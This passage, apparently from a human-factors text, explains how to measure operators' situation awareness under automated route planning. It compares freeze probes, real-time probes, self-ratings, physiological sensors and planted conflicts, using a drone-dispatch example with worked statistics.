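In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack predictions on expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. A computerised system helped the operators run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. They worked either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation, and at some point a valve failed to close. With more automation, the operators did not handle the failure significantly worse, and they scored higher on the awareness measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

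Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The valve failed, but the procedure system kept working, so the experiment did not test what happens when the automation fails. For the awareness measure, operators reported how important various readings were, not what they currently showed, and a well-trained operator might know a reading's importance without looking at it. The operators' own ratings suggested that they were more out of the loop with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure.

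The objection to the awareness measure seems right. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, just as a dispatcher can know that the pad is a bottleneck without knowing that B and D will clash there at 14:28. The point about the valve is a fair defence of the lumberjack model, but it matters less for planning. Operators of a planner often have to deal with a change in the world, such as a drone breaking down or a road flooding, while the software works as designed. The nuclear study offers some evidence that automation need not make people worse at handling such changes.

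Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) addressed each objection in *The Harder They Fall* and kept their sceptical conclusion. Their doubts predate this experiment. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists simulator studies going back to 1997. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so experiments on simple systems cannot reliably predict how people will perform in complex ones. More recently, they have examined several airline accidents to show how intricate automation failures are in practice, which is directly relevant to the argument about the valve.

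Neither side has settled the matter. An assessor could reasonably start by assuming some loss of awareness, but can find out whether it occurs in a particular control room only by testing the people who work there.

### Gathering information and making the decision

Part of the disagreement may come from treating automation as a single quantity. Irons and colleagues divide a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. They read the research as showing that automating acquisition can improve awareness, and automating analysis can too in some cases, but automating the decision lowers it. They note one study that found otherwise.

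The meta-analysis found a similar dividing line. In six of the experiments, the more automated system helped people choose what to do as well as assess the situation. In these six, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 across all the experiments with such data. Onnasch's team suggested that people keep the awareness needed to take over when they choose actions themselves. But the team looked for this dividing line after seeing the results, and the correlations describe performance, so the explanation based on awareness is their interpretation.

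*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation. With partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided when to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. Their faster responses suggest that they were more engaged, but don't measure what they understood.

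Automating the analysis may also reduce how much operators learn about the plan. Bainbridge mentions memory research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have to process its meaning. She wonders how much operators would learn about a process from a display so clear that they did not have to think. A dispatcher whose screen shows "D: 7-minute wait" has the answer to a global question, but may not know that B is the reason for the wait.

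These distinctions let us predict what will happen to individual items on the list. If a tool collects the booking times for the pad and flags the overlap, but leaves the charging order to the dispatcher, the dispatcher should still know most of the global items, because they are needed to choose the order. If the planner sets the order itself and shows a green tick for each delivery, the dispatcher will still be able to say whether every delivery will meet its deadline, but will probably lose track of which drones need the pad at the same time, because the job no longer requires knowing it. The first question dispatchers can't answer is likely to be "Would every delivery be on time if B charged first?", and they will need the answer when they see B waiting beside an empty pad.

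## Choosing a way to measure awareness

After sorting the items and predicting which ones operators will lose track of, the assessor can start measuring what operators know. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) counted 38 tools across 14 systematic reviews, most with little evidence of how well they work. Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, says that trials often require new systems to maintain or improve awareness, but testers have no standard way to measure it. An assessor of a planning system also needs separate results for local and global items, which several popular methods can't provide.

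### Stopping the simulation: SAGAT

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, is a freeze probe, meaning that the assessor asks questions while the simulation is stopped and the screens are blank. Endsley introduced it in 1988. Moens and colleagues have collected the published advice on how to run it, and a session that follows this advice goes as follows:

1. The assessor turns the list of items into questions with definite answers.
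2. The operators do three to five training trials to get used to the interruptions.
3. The simulation runs for at least three minutes before the first freeze.
4. At a moment the operator cannot predict, the assessor stops the simulation and hides every display.
5. The operator answers 10 to 15 questions in no more than two minutes.
6. The simulation resumes, with further freezes three to six minutes apart. Each scenario should have at least two or three.
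7. The assessor compares the answers with the true state of the simulation at each freeze.

SAGAT gives the percentage of correct answers for each question or group of questions. An assessor can therefore use it to distinguish local from global awareness by asking questions about both and keeping the scores separate.

The method needs a simulator, and someone has to write new questions for each job. It isn't practical in a live control room, where nobody can pause the drones.

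Blanking the screens also affects local and global questions differently. A dispatcher who can't remember when drone D reaches the charging pad could normally look it up in a second, so forgetting it matters little. But a dispatcher who hasn't worked out that B and D clash can't look it up if no display shows it. If a planner encourages people to look times up instead of remembering them, their local score in a freeze test could fall even though they can do the job just as well, and narrowing would then look like general loss.

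A question can also reveal part of its answer. A dispatcher who is asked "Which drones need the pad at the same time?" learns that some do, and will probably have checked which ones by the second freeze. Moens and colleagues trace this objection to Sarter and Woods, who argued in 1995 that the questions may change the awareness they are supposed to measure. Freezes did not worsen performance or workload in any of the 11 studies that looked for side effects. This suggests that freezes don't disrupt the task, but it does not show that people's knowledge stayed the same.

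There is little evidence on reliability. Cronbach's alpha measures how far the answers to different questions rise and fall together, and researchers often want a value of at least 0.70. In one study of nursing students, it was between 0.37 and 0.72. A low value may mean that the test is noisy or that its questions cover different kinds of knowledge, as a mixture of local and global questions would.

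### Asking while the work continues: SPAM

The Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, uses real-time probes. The assessor signals that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when they have time. The assessor then asks a single question with the screens still on, and records the answer and how long it took. An operator who already knows the answer, or knows where to find it, should respond faster than one who has to search.

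The questions can be part of the scenario. For example, a colleague of the assessor could phone the dispatcher, pretending to be from a clinic, and ask whether D will arrive on time. This makes the method feasible where a freeze is impossible, but answering the questions adds to the operator's work. In six of 15 studies, SPAM worsened performance or increased workload. Its scores also tend to vary with workload. Because operators can postpone a question until things are quiet, the assessor may learn little about busy periods.

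SPAM can also distinguish local from global awareness, but response times need careful interpretation. A question about two drones takes longer to answer than a question about one, even for someone who understands the plan perfectly, so the useful comparison is between times for the same question with and without the planner. Because the screens are on, a dispatcher may also work out the clash only when asked about it. A correct answer after 20 seconds shows that the dispatcher can find the clash when prompted, but not that they already knew about it.

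### How well the scores detect differences and predict performance

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the sensitivity of the two methods, meaning the percentage of studies in which a measure detected a difference in awareness that the researchers expected from theory. SAGAT had a sensitivity of 85.5% across 152 studies, and SPAM had 64%. In the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, its sensitivity was 94%. Some of the other studies had combined the answers to all the questions into a single score, which would also hide narrowing.

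These percentages favour SAGAT, but they are valid only if the expected differences really existed. If a new display did nothing for awareness, a measure that correctly showed no change would count as insensitive. And unless the same study used both methods, the comparison is partly between different tasks. Moens and colleagues still recommend SAGAT as current best practice, but point out that the evidence in their material for its validity comes from two reviews by its inventor. However, those reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many researchers.

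Endsley also examined how strongly awareness scores correlate with performance, and found high average correlations. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) showed that this was largely because Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. The median sample in these papers was 24 people. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be even marginally significant on a one-sided test, so weaker ones were excluded from the average. Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed 38 of the same papers using all 241 reported correlations, about half of which Endsley's rule would have excluded.

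| Analysis | Results included | Mean correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Endsley, SAGAT | Significant or nearly significant only | 0.46 |
| Endsley, SPAM | Significant or nearly significant only | 0.41 |
| Bakdash and colleagues, all measures | All 241 reported in 38 papers | 0.29 |

Endsley had also given a paper full marks for predicting performance if at least one of its correlations was significant. This standard is easy to meet. If the true correlation is 0.29, one test on 24 people has a 41% chance of being significant, and a paper with three such independent tests has about an 80% chance of at least one significant result.

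Bakdash and colleagues (2021) then carried out a larger meta-analysis of 678 correlations from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The mean correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, so awareness scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. Bakdash and colleagues concluded that improving people's awareness may not meaningfully improve their performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, described the association with performance as moderately positive.

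The figure of 0.26 is the better guide, because it does not depend on selecting the successes. It may still understate the importance of global awareness in planning, because noisy tests weaken any correlation and knowing about a coupling affects the outcome only when the coupling causes trouble. On a day when B and D reach the pad an hour apart, a dispatcher who understands the pad will deliver no better than one who has never thought about it. But almost any weak result could be excused this way, so the way to test the explanation is to create a situation in which the coupling matters and see whether the people who know about it do better.

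### Self-ratings and observer ratings

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, is the most common self-rating. After the task, operators rate their own understanding, the demands on their attention, and how much attention they had available. The usual score is:

> awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Self-rating takes a few minutes, works for any job and needs no simulator, but it doesn't separate local from global awareness. An assessor could ask operators to rate their grasp of "the plan as a whole", but, as with all self-ratings, people can't take into account what they don't know they are missing. A dispatcher who has never heard of the clash over the pad sees four routes with green ticks and can reasonably report a good understanding.

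Another problem with the formula is that any planner that reduces workload will tend to score well. Suppose a dispatcher who plans by hand gives a 6 out of 7 for all three quantities. The score is 6 − (6 − 6) = 6. With a planner, the same dispatcher rates demand at only 2, and the score becomes 6 − (2 − 6) = 10. The score has risen by two thirds because the work got easier, although the dispatcher's understanding hasn't changed.

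The evidence against self-ratings is fairly consistent. According to Moens and colleagues, most studies found no significant correlation between SART and the probes, and people tend to rate their awareness higher after a success. One study used QUASA, in which people answer true-or-false questions and rate their confidence in each answer. People with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate.

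Self-ratings are still useful for measuring confidence. If dispatchers get 40% of the global questions right but say they understand the plan very well, they are unlikely to go looking for what they have missed. The assessor needs both the test scores and the self-ratings to discover this overconfidence.

Trained observers can also rate an operator's awareness from behaviour, a method used mostly in healthcare. Observers tend to agree less about awareness than about other skills, such as communication, presumably because they can't see it. The method probably suits planning badly, because a dispatcher who has checked the pad and found no problem may look like one who is only staring at the screen.

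### Performance indicators

On-time deliveries, errors and reaction times are easy to collect because the system usually logs them anyway, but they are difficult to treat as evidence of awareness. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had 30 people operate a simulated armoured vehicle and measured how long they took to destroy each obstacle. They state that a shorter time "proves" a higher level of awareness. But their more automated condition transferred some manual steps, such as selecting and loading ammunition, to the machine, which could shorten the time even if the crew's awareness did not improve. They also measured awareness with SAGAT and SART, so they did not rely on times alone.

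Measuring awareness by results cannot reveal when someone succeeded without understanding the situation. People worry about this possibility with automated planners. If the software already makes B wait until D has charged, every delivery will be on time even if the dispatcher is not paying attention.

Performance indicators cannot distinguish local from global awareness either. A late delivery could result from a misread arrival time, an unnoticed clash, or an unpredictable headwind. The indicators do measure how well the person and the planner perform together, which an assessor will want to know for other reasons.

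### Estimates from the eyes, heart and brain

Sensors can record continuously without interrupting anyone. The assessor fits and calibrates the equipment, records a resting baseline, and calculates quantities such as how long the eyes stay on each part of the screen. To turn these quantities into an estimate of awareness, the assessor also needs scores from another test, usually freeze probes, and a statistical model that links the two.

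Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, did this unusually thoroughly. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) They had 31 people, most of them not pilots, do a simulated flying job with four subtasks: watching warning lights and dials, supervising an autopilot, answering radio calls and pumping fuel between tanks. Six sensors recorded eye movements, heartbeat, breathing, the skin's electrical conductance, and two measures of brain activity. The simulation froze 12 times during the 24-minute session, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness, drawn from a bank of 91.

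The researchers then tried to predict the scores from the signals. They measured accuracy with Q², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The first method put all the signals into one model, and the second made a separate prediction from each sensor and then combined the predictions.

| Score predicted | One model | Combined predictions |
|---|---|---|
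| Level 1, perception | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Level 2, comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Level 3, projection | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 |

When the researchers shuffled the awareness scores so that they no longer matched the signals, none of the 50 models trained on them did as well. A version using only brain waves and eye movements reached 0.48 for the total. Smith and colleagues see this as evidence that the signals carry information about awareness, but say the method may not yet be accurate enough for use during operations.

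It may also be less accurate for new people. The researchers tested the models on held-back data from the same 31 participants whose data they used to build them, so the models could partly have learned to recognise who tends to score well. Each score was an average over three neighbouring trials, so the test scores probably shared some trials with the scores used to build the models. The researchers did leave out one participant at a time in an internal check when selecting models, but the figures in the table do not come from that check.

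We can't learn anything about global awareness from the study, because each target was a pooled score. Some of the 91 questions concern couplings. For example, the autopilot disengages when several other aircraft are nearby, and participants could learn about those aircraft only from the radio. The question "Do you expect the autopilot to go manual (fail) soon?" may therefore require combining two subtasks, whereas "Is the autopilot in manual mode?" would be local. The researchers scored both kinds of question together. They also corrected for difficulty by subtracting the proportion of participants who got each question right from each answer to it. That made sense for their purpose, but if everyone had done badly on the global questions, the correction would have removed the evidence. Someone with the original answers could rescore them.

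Eye tracking alone mostly measures perception. Moens and colleagues cite a review in which only four of the ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation. For a planner, eye tracking may be more useful for ruling out awareness. If the arrival times of B and D are on separate pages and the dispatcher opened only one page, they cannot have discovered the clash from the screen, though opening both does not show that they compared the times. The equipment also needs steady lighting and calibration for each person, and can be uncomfortable for people with glasses.

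### Planting a conflict

None of these methods shows whether operators would notice a clash without a prompt. To find out, the assessor can plant a clash and wait to see whether they notice it. The clash should be visible only to someone who combines two or more sub-plans.

In the drone example, a session might begin with a sound plan in which B reaches the pad at 14:10 and leaves at 14:25, three minutes before D arrives. At 14:00, the assessor introduces a headwind that delays B by ten minutes. B still has plenty of slack, so its green tick stays on. But B will now occupy the pad until 14:35, so D will deliver two minutes late. The dispatcher can prevent this by holding B back before it lands at 14:20.

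1. Before the session, the assessor checks that the screens contain enough information to reveal the clash, and that no alarm will announce it.
2. The assessor fixes the moment when the clash becomes discoverable (14:00) and the last moment when the operator can prevent the harm (14:20).
3. The assessor decides what will count as noticing. It could be a remark, a phone call, or an order to hold B.
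4. The operator works as usual, without any warning that the session contains a test of this kind.
5. The assessor records whether the operator notices, and how long after 14:00.
6. Afterwards, the assessor asks what the operator saw and why they acted or didn't.

The results are a detection rate and a delay. If 12 of 20 dispatchers notice the clash, the detection rate is 60%. Averaging the delay over only those 12 would make the group look quicker than it was, so the assessor should always report how many never noticed. Running the same session without the clash, using different dispatchers, shows how many would have held B back anyway.

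This is still a performance measure, but it is less circular than counting late deliveries, because the assessor decides in advance what a person would have to know to respond. It also requires the dispatcher to think of the pad unaided, as on a real shift, whereas a question would direct the dispatcher's attention to it. But inaction is harder to interpret than a wrong answer to a question. Step 6 is necessary because a dispatcher who does nothing about the clash may have missed it, or may have seen it and decided that two minutes didn't matter.

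The assessor can instead plant a planner failure, for example by making the software ignore a deadline or stop updating one drone's position. The dispatcher then has to doubt the tool as well as understand the plan, whereas in the headwind case each route is still valid and the dispatcher only has to understand the plan. The dispute over the nuclear simulator, where a valve failed but the software kept working, was partly about mixing up these two situations.

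Only the first planted event gives an uncontaminated result. Until then, operators' trust in the planner reflects their experience with it. Afterwards they know that it can fail and that someone may be testing them, so they check more, and a second event would measure detection by suspicious operators. Asking about the pad earlier in the session would have a similar effect, a risk that Casner and Schooler avoided with their pilots. The assessor should therefore ask the global questions after the planted event, and ask participants not to tell colleagues about it.

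The test needs many participants because each person gives only one clean yes or no, and nobody can take it both with and without the planner, so the assessor needs separate groups. If 12 out of 20 people detect the clash, that result is compatible with a true detection rate from about 36% to 81%. A control room with eight dispatchers is too small for a precise figure, but if six of the eight miss the clash, the manager can see there is a problem without one.

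### Which measure for which purpose

| Purpose of the assessment | Measure | Separates local from global? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two planning tools in a simulator | Freeze probes (SAGAT) | Yes, with both kinds of question |
| Check understanding during work that cannot stop | Real-time probes (SPAM) | Yes, but compare times only for the same question |
| Find out whether operators notice a clash unprompted | One planted conflict per person | Tests global awareness of one coupling |
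| Find out whether operators notice when the planner is wrong | One planted planner failure per person | Only if the error is visible solely across sub-plans |
| See whether operators are overconfident | Self-ratings alongside freeze probes | The probes do; the ratings don't |
| Find out which information operators never looked at | Eye tracking | No, but it can rule out some comparisons |
| Judge how well operator and planner work together | Performance indicators | No |

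## Writing and scoring separate local and global questions

A freeze test can separate local from global awareness only if the two sets of questions are otherwise alike. If the global questions are also harder, or easier to guess, the gap between the scores will partly reflect that. The assessor also needs scores from work with and without the planner, because narrowing and general loss of awareness are both changes, which a single round of testing can't show.

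### Six questions for the drone dispatcher

Suppose the assessor freezes the drone simulation at 14:10. Drones B and D are about to clash over the charging pad, and the dispatcher has not changed the charging order. These questions would suit that moment, with the correct answers in italics:

| Level | Local question | Global question |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | When is B due at the pad? *14:20*, 14:28, 14:35 or 14:43 | Which drones are due on the pad at the same time? A and B, *B and D*, C and D, or no two drones |
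| Comprehension | How many minutes will D have to spare at its clinic if nothing delays it? *5*, 10, 15 or 25 | How many minutes will D have to wait for the pad? 0, *7*, 10 or 15 |
| Projection | If a headwind costs B ten minutes after it leaves the pad, when will B deliver? 14:55, *15:05*, 15:10 or 15:20 | If D charged first, which deliveries would be late? *None*, B only, D only, or B and D |

The two questions in each row test the same level of awareness. Every question has four options, so blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Many of the wrong options are real times from the plan, such as 14:28, when D reaches the pad. Recognising a familiar number is therefore not enough to answer correctly.

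A small change of wording can turn a local question into a global one. If the headwind delayed B by ten minutes *before* the pad, D would get there first and B would have to wait, so B would deliver at 15:18 instead of 15:05. Only someone who knew about D could work out the later time.

One question can also reveal the answer to another. A dispatcher who reads "How many minutes will D have to wait for the pad?" can guess that D is part of a clash, so the dispatcher should see one question at a time, in the order of the table, and be unable to go back. "No two drones" also has to be the correct answer at some freezes, or dispatchers will learn to rule it out.

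Dispatchers who plan by hand will produce different plans, so the right answers will differ too, and the simulator has to record the plan in force at each freeze. In a chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), Endsley suggests that an experienced observer with access to all the information can supply any answers the computer can't. If people type their answers instead of choosing from a list, she recommends accepting anything within a tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour for an aircraft's speed. For a planner, the tolerance should be too small to change the outcome. A six-minute error is harmless for B's delivery time but would hide a missed deadline for D.

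### Why global questions tend to be harder

A global question usually requires more facts than a local one. Suppose a dispatcher has an 80% chance of knowing any particular time in the plan. If these chances are independent, the chance of knowing two times is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the dispatcher still has to compare them. People will therefore tend to score lower on global questions whether or not they have a planner, and a lower global score alone doesn't show that the planner caused the difference.

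The same arithmetic can make general loss look like narrowing. If the chance of knowing each time drops from 90% to 80%, the local score falls by 10 points. The chance of knowing both times needed for a global question drops from 81% to 64%, so the global score falls by 17 points, even though the dispatchers are no worse at fitting the parts together. A drop in the global score is much stronger evidence of narrowing if local scores hold steady or rise.

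### Piloting and timing

The assessor can reduce these problems by trying out the questions on three small groups:

1. People who have the whole plan on paper and plenty of time should get nearly everything right. If they don't, the wording is unclear or the answer key is wrong.
2. Experienced dispatchers who have not seen the plan should get about 25%. If they do much better, general knowledge is enough to answer the question. They might know, for instance, that B and D always share the pad. The assessor can fix this by changing which drones need to charge from one scenario to the next.
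3. Dispatchers who plan by hand should get similar scores on the local and global questions, preferably around 70%, which leaves room for both scores to rise or fall.

The scenarios need piloting as well. When Márquez piloted the Moon planner, the trials varied too much in difficulty for her to compare performance accurately, so she took more care to choose equally difficult trials for the main experiment. A scheduling tool may add to this problem by packing the pad more tightly than a person would. Its plans then contain more couplings, which makes the global questions about them harder. Timing the people with paper copies as they answer questions about the tool's plans and about plans made by a person should show whether this happens.

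Freezes should come at random moments. Endsley's chapter warns that if freezes always accompany certain events, people work out the pattern and prepare for the freezes. But at a random moment there may be no clash to ask about. One solution is to freeze at a random minute within the period when people can discover the clash and still prevent it, and to add other freezes when nothing is wrong.

### A worked example

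The numbers in this example are invented. Sixteen dispatchers run the drone service both by hand and with an automated planner, in either order. The simulation freezes four times under each arrangement, and at each freeze every dispatcher answers three local and three global questions. This gives 16 × 4 × 3 = 192 answers in each of four cells: local and global questions, each with and without the planner.

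| | Local | Global | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual planning | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| With the planner | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Change | +10 points | −20 points | −5 points |

The pooled score would be the same if a general loss of awareness had reduced both the local and global scores to 65%. The separate scores show that dispatchers learned more about the individual drones but lost track of how the drones affect one another.

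The *interaction* measures how differently the planner affected the two kinds of knowledge. It is the change in the local score minus the change in the global score:

> (80 − 70) − (50 − 70) = 30 points

If both scores had fallen to 65%, the interaction would be zero. The assessor should report the two changes along with the interaction, because an interaction of 30 points could also come from an improvement, in which local scores rose to 100% while global scores stayed at 70%.

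### Correcting for guessing

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose people know the answers to a proportion *k* of the questions and guess the rest, with a probability *g* of guessing right. The proportion they get right is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so:

> *k* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

With four options, *g* is 0.25, and the planner's global score of 50% becomes (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 33%.

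| Corrected for guessing | Local | Global | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual planning | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| With the planner | 73% | 33% | 53% |

The correction raises the interaction from 30 to 40 points, but it increases the margin of error by the same proportion, so the evidence is no stronger.

The correction matters more when questions have different numbers of options. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) used multiple-choice questions to test people who were gathering materials and making tools with a robot. The question about the human's current action had four options, and the one about the robot's had nine. If people got 50% on both, the corrected scores would be 33% and 44%, so they would know more about the robot.

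The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess evenly among all the options, but a dispatcher may rule out two options and guess between the others. The pilot group that has not seen the plan can provide a more realistic value of *g*. If they get 40% of the answers right, a raw score of 70% corresponds to 50% knowledge, not 60%. The formula also assumes that everyone answers every question. Endsley's chapter recommends encouraging people to guess and marking blanks as wrong. Without that encouragement, cautious dispatchers would score lower than bold ones who know just as much.

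### How many answers are enough

The standard error shows how much a result would typically vary if the assessor repeated the test. If every answer were independent, the variance of each cell would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers. The standard error of the interaction comes from adding up all four:

> √[(0.21 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.25) / 192] = 0.066, or 6.6 points

| | 192 answers per cell | 54 answers per cell |
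|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the interaction | 6.6 points | 12.4 points |
| Approximate 95% interval around 30 points | 17 to 43 | 6 to 54 |

These figures are for raw scores. With 54 answers per cell, even a very large interaction is only just distinguishable from zero, and a 20-point interaction would not be.

Marquez and Cummings tested 27 people on the Moon planner and asked each of them two perception questions and two comprehension questions at each level of automation. This gave 54 answers of each type per level, which is a realistic number. If they had instead asked one local and one global question after each trial, they could have detected only a very large difference between local and global scores.

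According to Endsley's chapter, 30 to 60 answers per question in each condition have been adequate when the same people take part in every condition. The invented test has 64. But an interaction combines four scores and a simple comparison only two, so the interaction needs roughly twice as many answers per cell for the same precision.

### Several answers from the same person

The 192 answers in each cell aren't independent, because they come from only 16 people. A dispatcher who never understood that the pad takes one drone at a time will probably get all 12 global questions wrong. Differences in general ability largely cancel out when each person works both with and without the planner, but people may also differ in how the planner affects them.

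Suppose the true interaction varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 16 people, this adds an uncertainty of 30/√16 = 7.5 points, and the overall standard error rises from 6.6 to about 10. Reducing this added uncertainty requires testing more people, not asking the same 16 people more questions.

A *mixed-effects model* takes this into account. It estimates the average effect of the planner and, at the same time, how much people and questions vary around that average. A simple version is:

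> log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + planner + global + (planner × global) + person + question

The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The "planner" term adjusts for answers given with the planner, the "global" term adjusts for global questions, and "planner × global" is their interaction. The assessor should also let the planner's effects differ between people, including its extra effect on global questions. In the invented data, the planner raises the odds of a correct local answer from 2.33 to 4 and lowers the odds of a correct global answer from 2.33 to 1. Ignoring differences between people and questions, the interaction is −1.39 in log-odds, so the factor by which the planner multiplies the global odds is a quarter of the factor for the local odds.

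Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether scores are compared in percentage points or log-odds. If local scores fall from 90% to 80% and global scores fall from 60% to 40%, the interaction is 10 percentage points. But the odds fall by the same factor in both cases, from 9 to 4 and from 1.5 to 0.67, so there is no interaction in log-odds. An assessor who gets this result should not call it narrowing, especially as local scores fell too. In the worked example, the scores move in opposite directions, so the interaction is present on both scales.

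### The nearest published example

Published experiments that score local and global questions about an automated plan separately are hard to find. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) comes close, but it separates questions about a robot from questions about its surroundings. Thirty people did a mock search-and-rescue task in a cluttered room while a robot dog went ahead to find places that needed attention. Half wore augmented-reality glasses that drew the robot's path on the floor, and the other half had the same information on a phone map.

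The researchers froze the task three times. Each time, they asked one perception, one comprehension and one projection question about the robot, and one of each about the surroundings. They analysed the answers with a mixed-effects model that included the interaction between the type of display, the subject of the question and the level of awareness.

At the perception level, the glasses helped people more with questions about the robot than with questions about the surroundings (interaction of 1.70 in log-odds, p = 0.028). This advantage disappeared at the projection level, and the glasses made no significant difference to awareness of the surroundings at any level. A single pooled score would have hidden this pattern.

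The result is fragile, because each combination of display, subject and level had only 45 answers. Of the three perception questions about the robot, only one showed a significant difference when examined separately. At the first freeze, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The model had terms for people and freezes but not for individual questions, so it's hard to tell whether the glasses improved awareness of the robot generally or just helped with that question.

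The categories also don't correspond to local and global. The questions about the robot included both "In what direction was the robot moving?", which is about one thing, and "Who was closer to the next task location: you or the robot?", which requires a comparison. Someone with the original answers could re-sort them as local or global, although the search task had fewer couplings than most schedules.

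Some questions gave away information. At the third freeze, participants had to say whether another person was entering the area and what that person was doing. Anyone who read the second question before answering the first would know someone was there. The freezes also came at fixed points, which was reasonable because each participant did the task only once and the researchers wanted to ask about particular events. Dispatchers who go through several sessions would begin to expect the freezes.

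### What can distort the comparison

A score near 100% can barely rise, and it may not fall much when people know slightly less. If the local questions are very easy, dispatchers might get nearly all of them right even after losing some local knowledge, and a loss of both local and global awareness would look like narrowing. In the Moon planner experiment, 12 of the 27 participants answered all four questions correctly when they chose the waypoints themselves. Their understanding may have been better than four questions could measure, in which case the test would understate any loss of understanding under more automation.

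Dispatchers who are repeatedly asked about the pad also learn to watch it. In her chapter, Endsley points out that awareness may appear to improve in one area only because attention has been taken from another. She recommends drawing questions at random from the full list of things the operator needs to know. If the assessor needs certain questions at every freeze, she advises adding a random selection of others. For the dispatcher, these might cover batteries, weather and clinic opening hours. The global questions should also cover more than one kind of coupling, so that dispatchers can't do well just by watching the pad.

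The order of the conditions matters for the same reason. If everyone plans by hand first, they will already know which questions to expect when they start using the planner, and the test may miss a loss of global awareness. Fatigue would have the opposite effect. The usual remedy is to have half the participants start with each condition, but this works only if the first condition affects the second equally in both orders. In Márquez's pilot, people who started with the hard cost function did better than those who started with the easy one, and alternating the order did not solve the problem. In the main experiment, she therefore always put the less automated mode first.

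Each trial had its own pair of awareness questions, so participants answered four questions after planning with less automation and four different ones after planning with more. If the second set was harder, scores would have fallen even if the automation had no effect on awareness. Rotating the questions between conditions prevents this. If learning is still a serious concern, the assessor can use a separate group for each condition, but will need more people because differences in ability no longer cancel out.

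### Asking how sure people are

To find out which mistakes operators are confident about, the assessor can ask "Are you sure?" after each answer. These invented figures divide up every 100 answers to the global questions in the worked example:

| | Right and sure | Right but unsure | Wrong but sure | Wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual planning | 55 | 15 | 8 | 22 |
| With the planner | 40 | 10 | 35 | 15 |

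Dispatchers were sure of 63 answers with manual planning and 75 with the planner, but the share of those answers that were right fell from 87% to 53%. The number of wrong answers they were sure of rose from 8 to 35. These errors are the most dangerous because they are the hardest for dispatchers to correct for themselves.

Qu and colleagues found weak evidence of a similar mismatch. People with the glasses were slightly more confident than people with phones that they would notice unexpected changes around them (3.0 versus 2.5 out of 5), but they did no better on the questions about the surroundings. The difference in confidence was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the researchers asked about confidence only once, after the task. Confidence ratings for each answer would have shown whether the more confident people were the ones who answered incorrectly.

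These ratings also help check the correction for guessing. If dispatchers can mark an answer as a pure guess, about a quarter of the answers they mark this way should be right. A much higher proportion would mean that dispatchers can rule out some of the options and that 0.25 is too low for *g*.

The assessor should then look at which wrong answers dispatchers were sure about. If many are certain that D will not wait for the pad, the green tick beside D's delivery time may be the reason. If they are certain that D will wait 15 minutes, they have noticed the clash but probably think that B and D will arrive together.

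## What experiments with automated route planning found

The early experiments on automated route planning recorded which routes people chose and how good those routes were, but not what people knew about them. The results show how people respond when software gives them a route, including which alternatives they try and when they accept a bad suggestion, but they can't show whether anyone lost global situation awareness. A later experiment with the Moon planner tried to connect this behaviour to awareness.

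### Thirty airline pilots

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a program for changing a flight's route in the air, for example to avoid a storm. A map showed the current weather and a forecast for an hour later, and a second screen compared up to four routes by arrival time, distance and remaining fuel. Every pilot could see the same weather, but the program came in three versions, each used by ten pilots:

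| Version | Where the route came from |
|---|---|
| Sketching | The pilot clicked on one navigational point after another, and the program filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival times |
| On request | The pilot could also set the worst turbulence and rain he would accept, and ask for the shortest route within those limits |
| Automatic | The program also proposed a route free of forecast turbulence and rain as soon as it detected a problem |

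The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. After training, they all worked through the same four cases in the same order.

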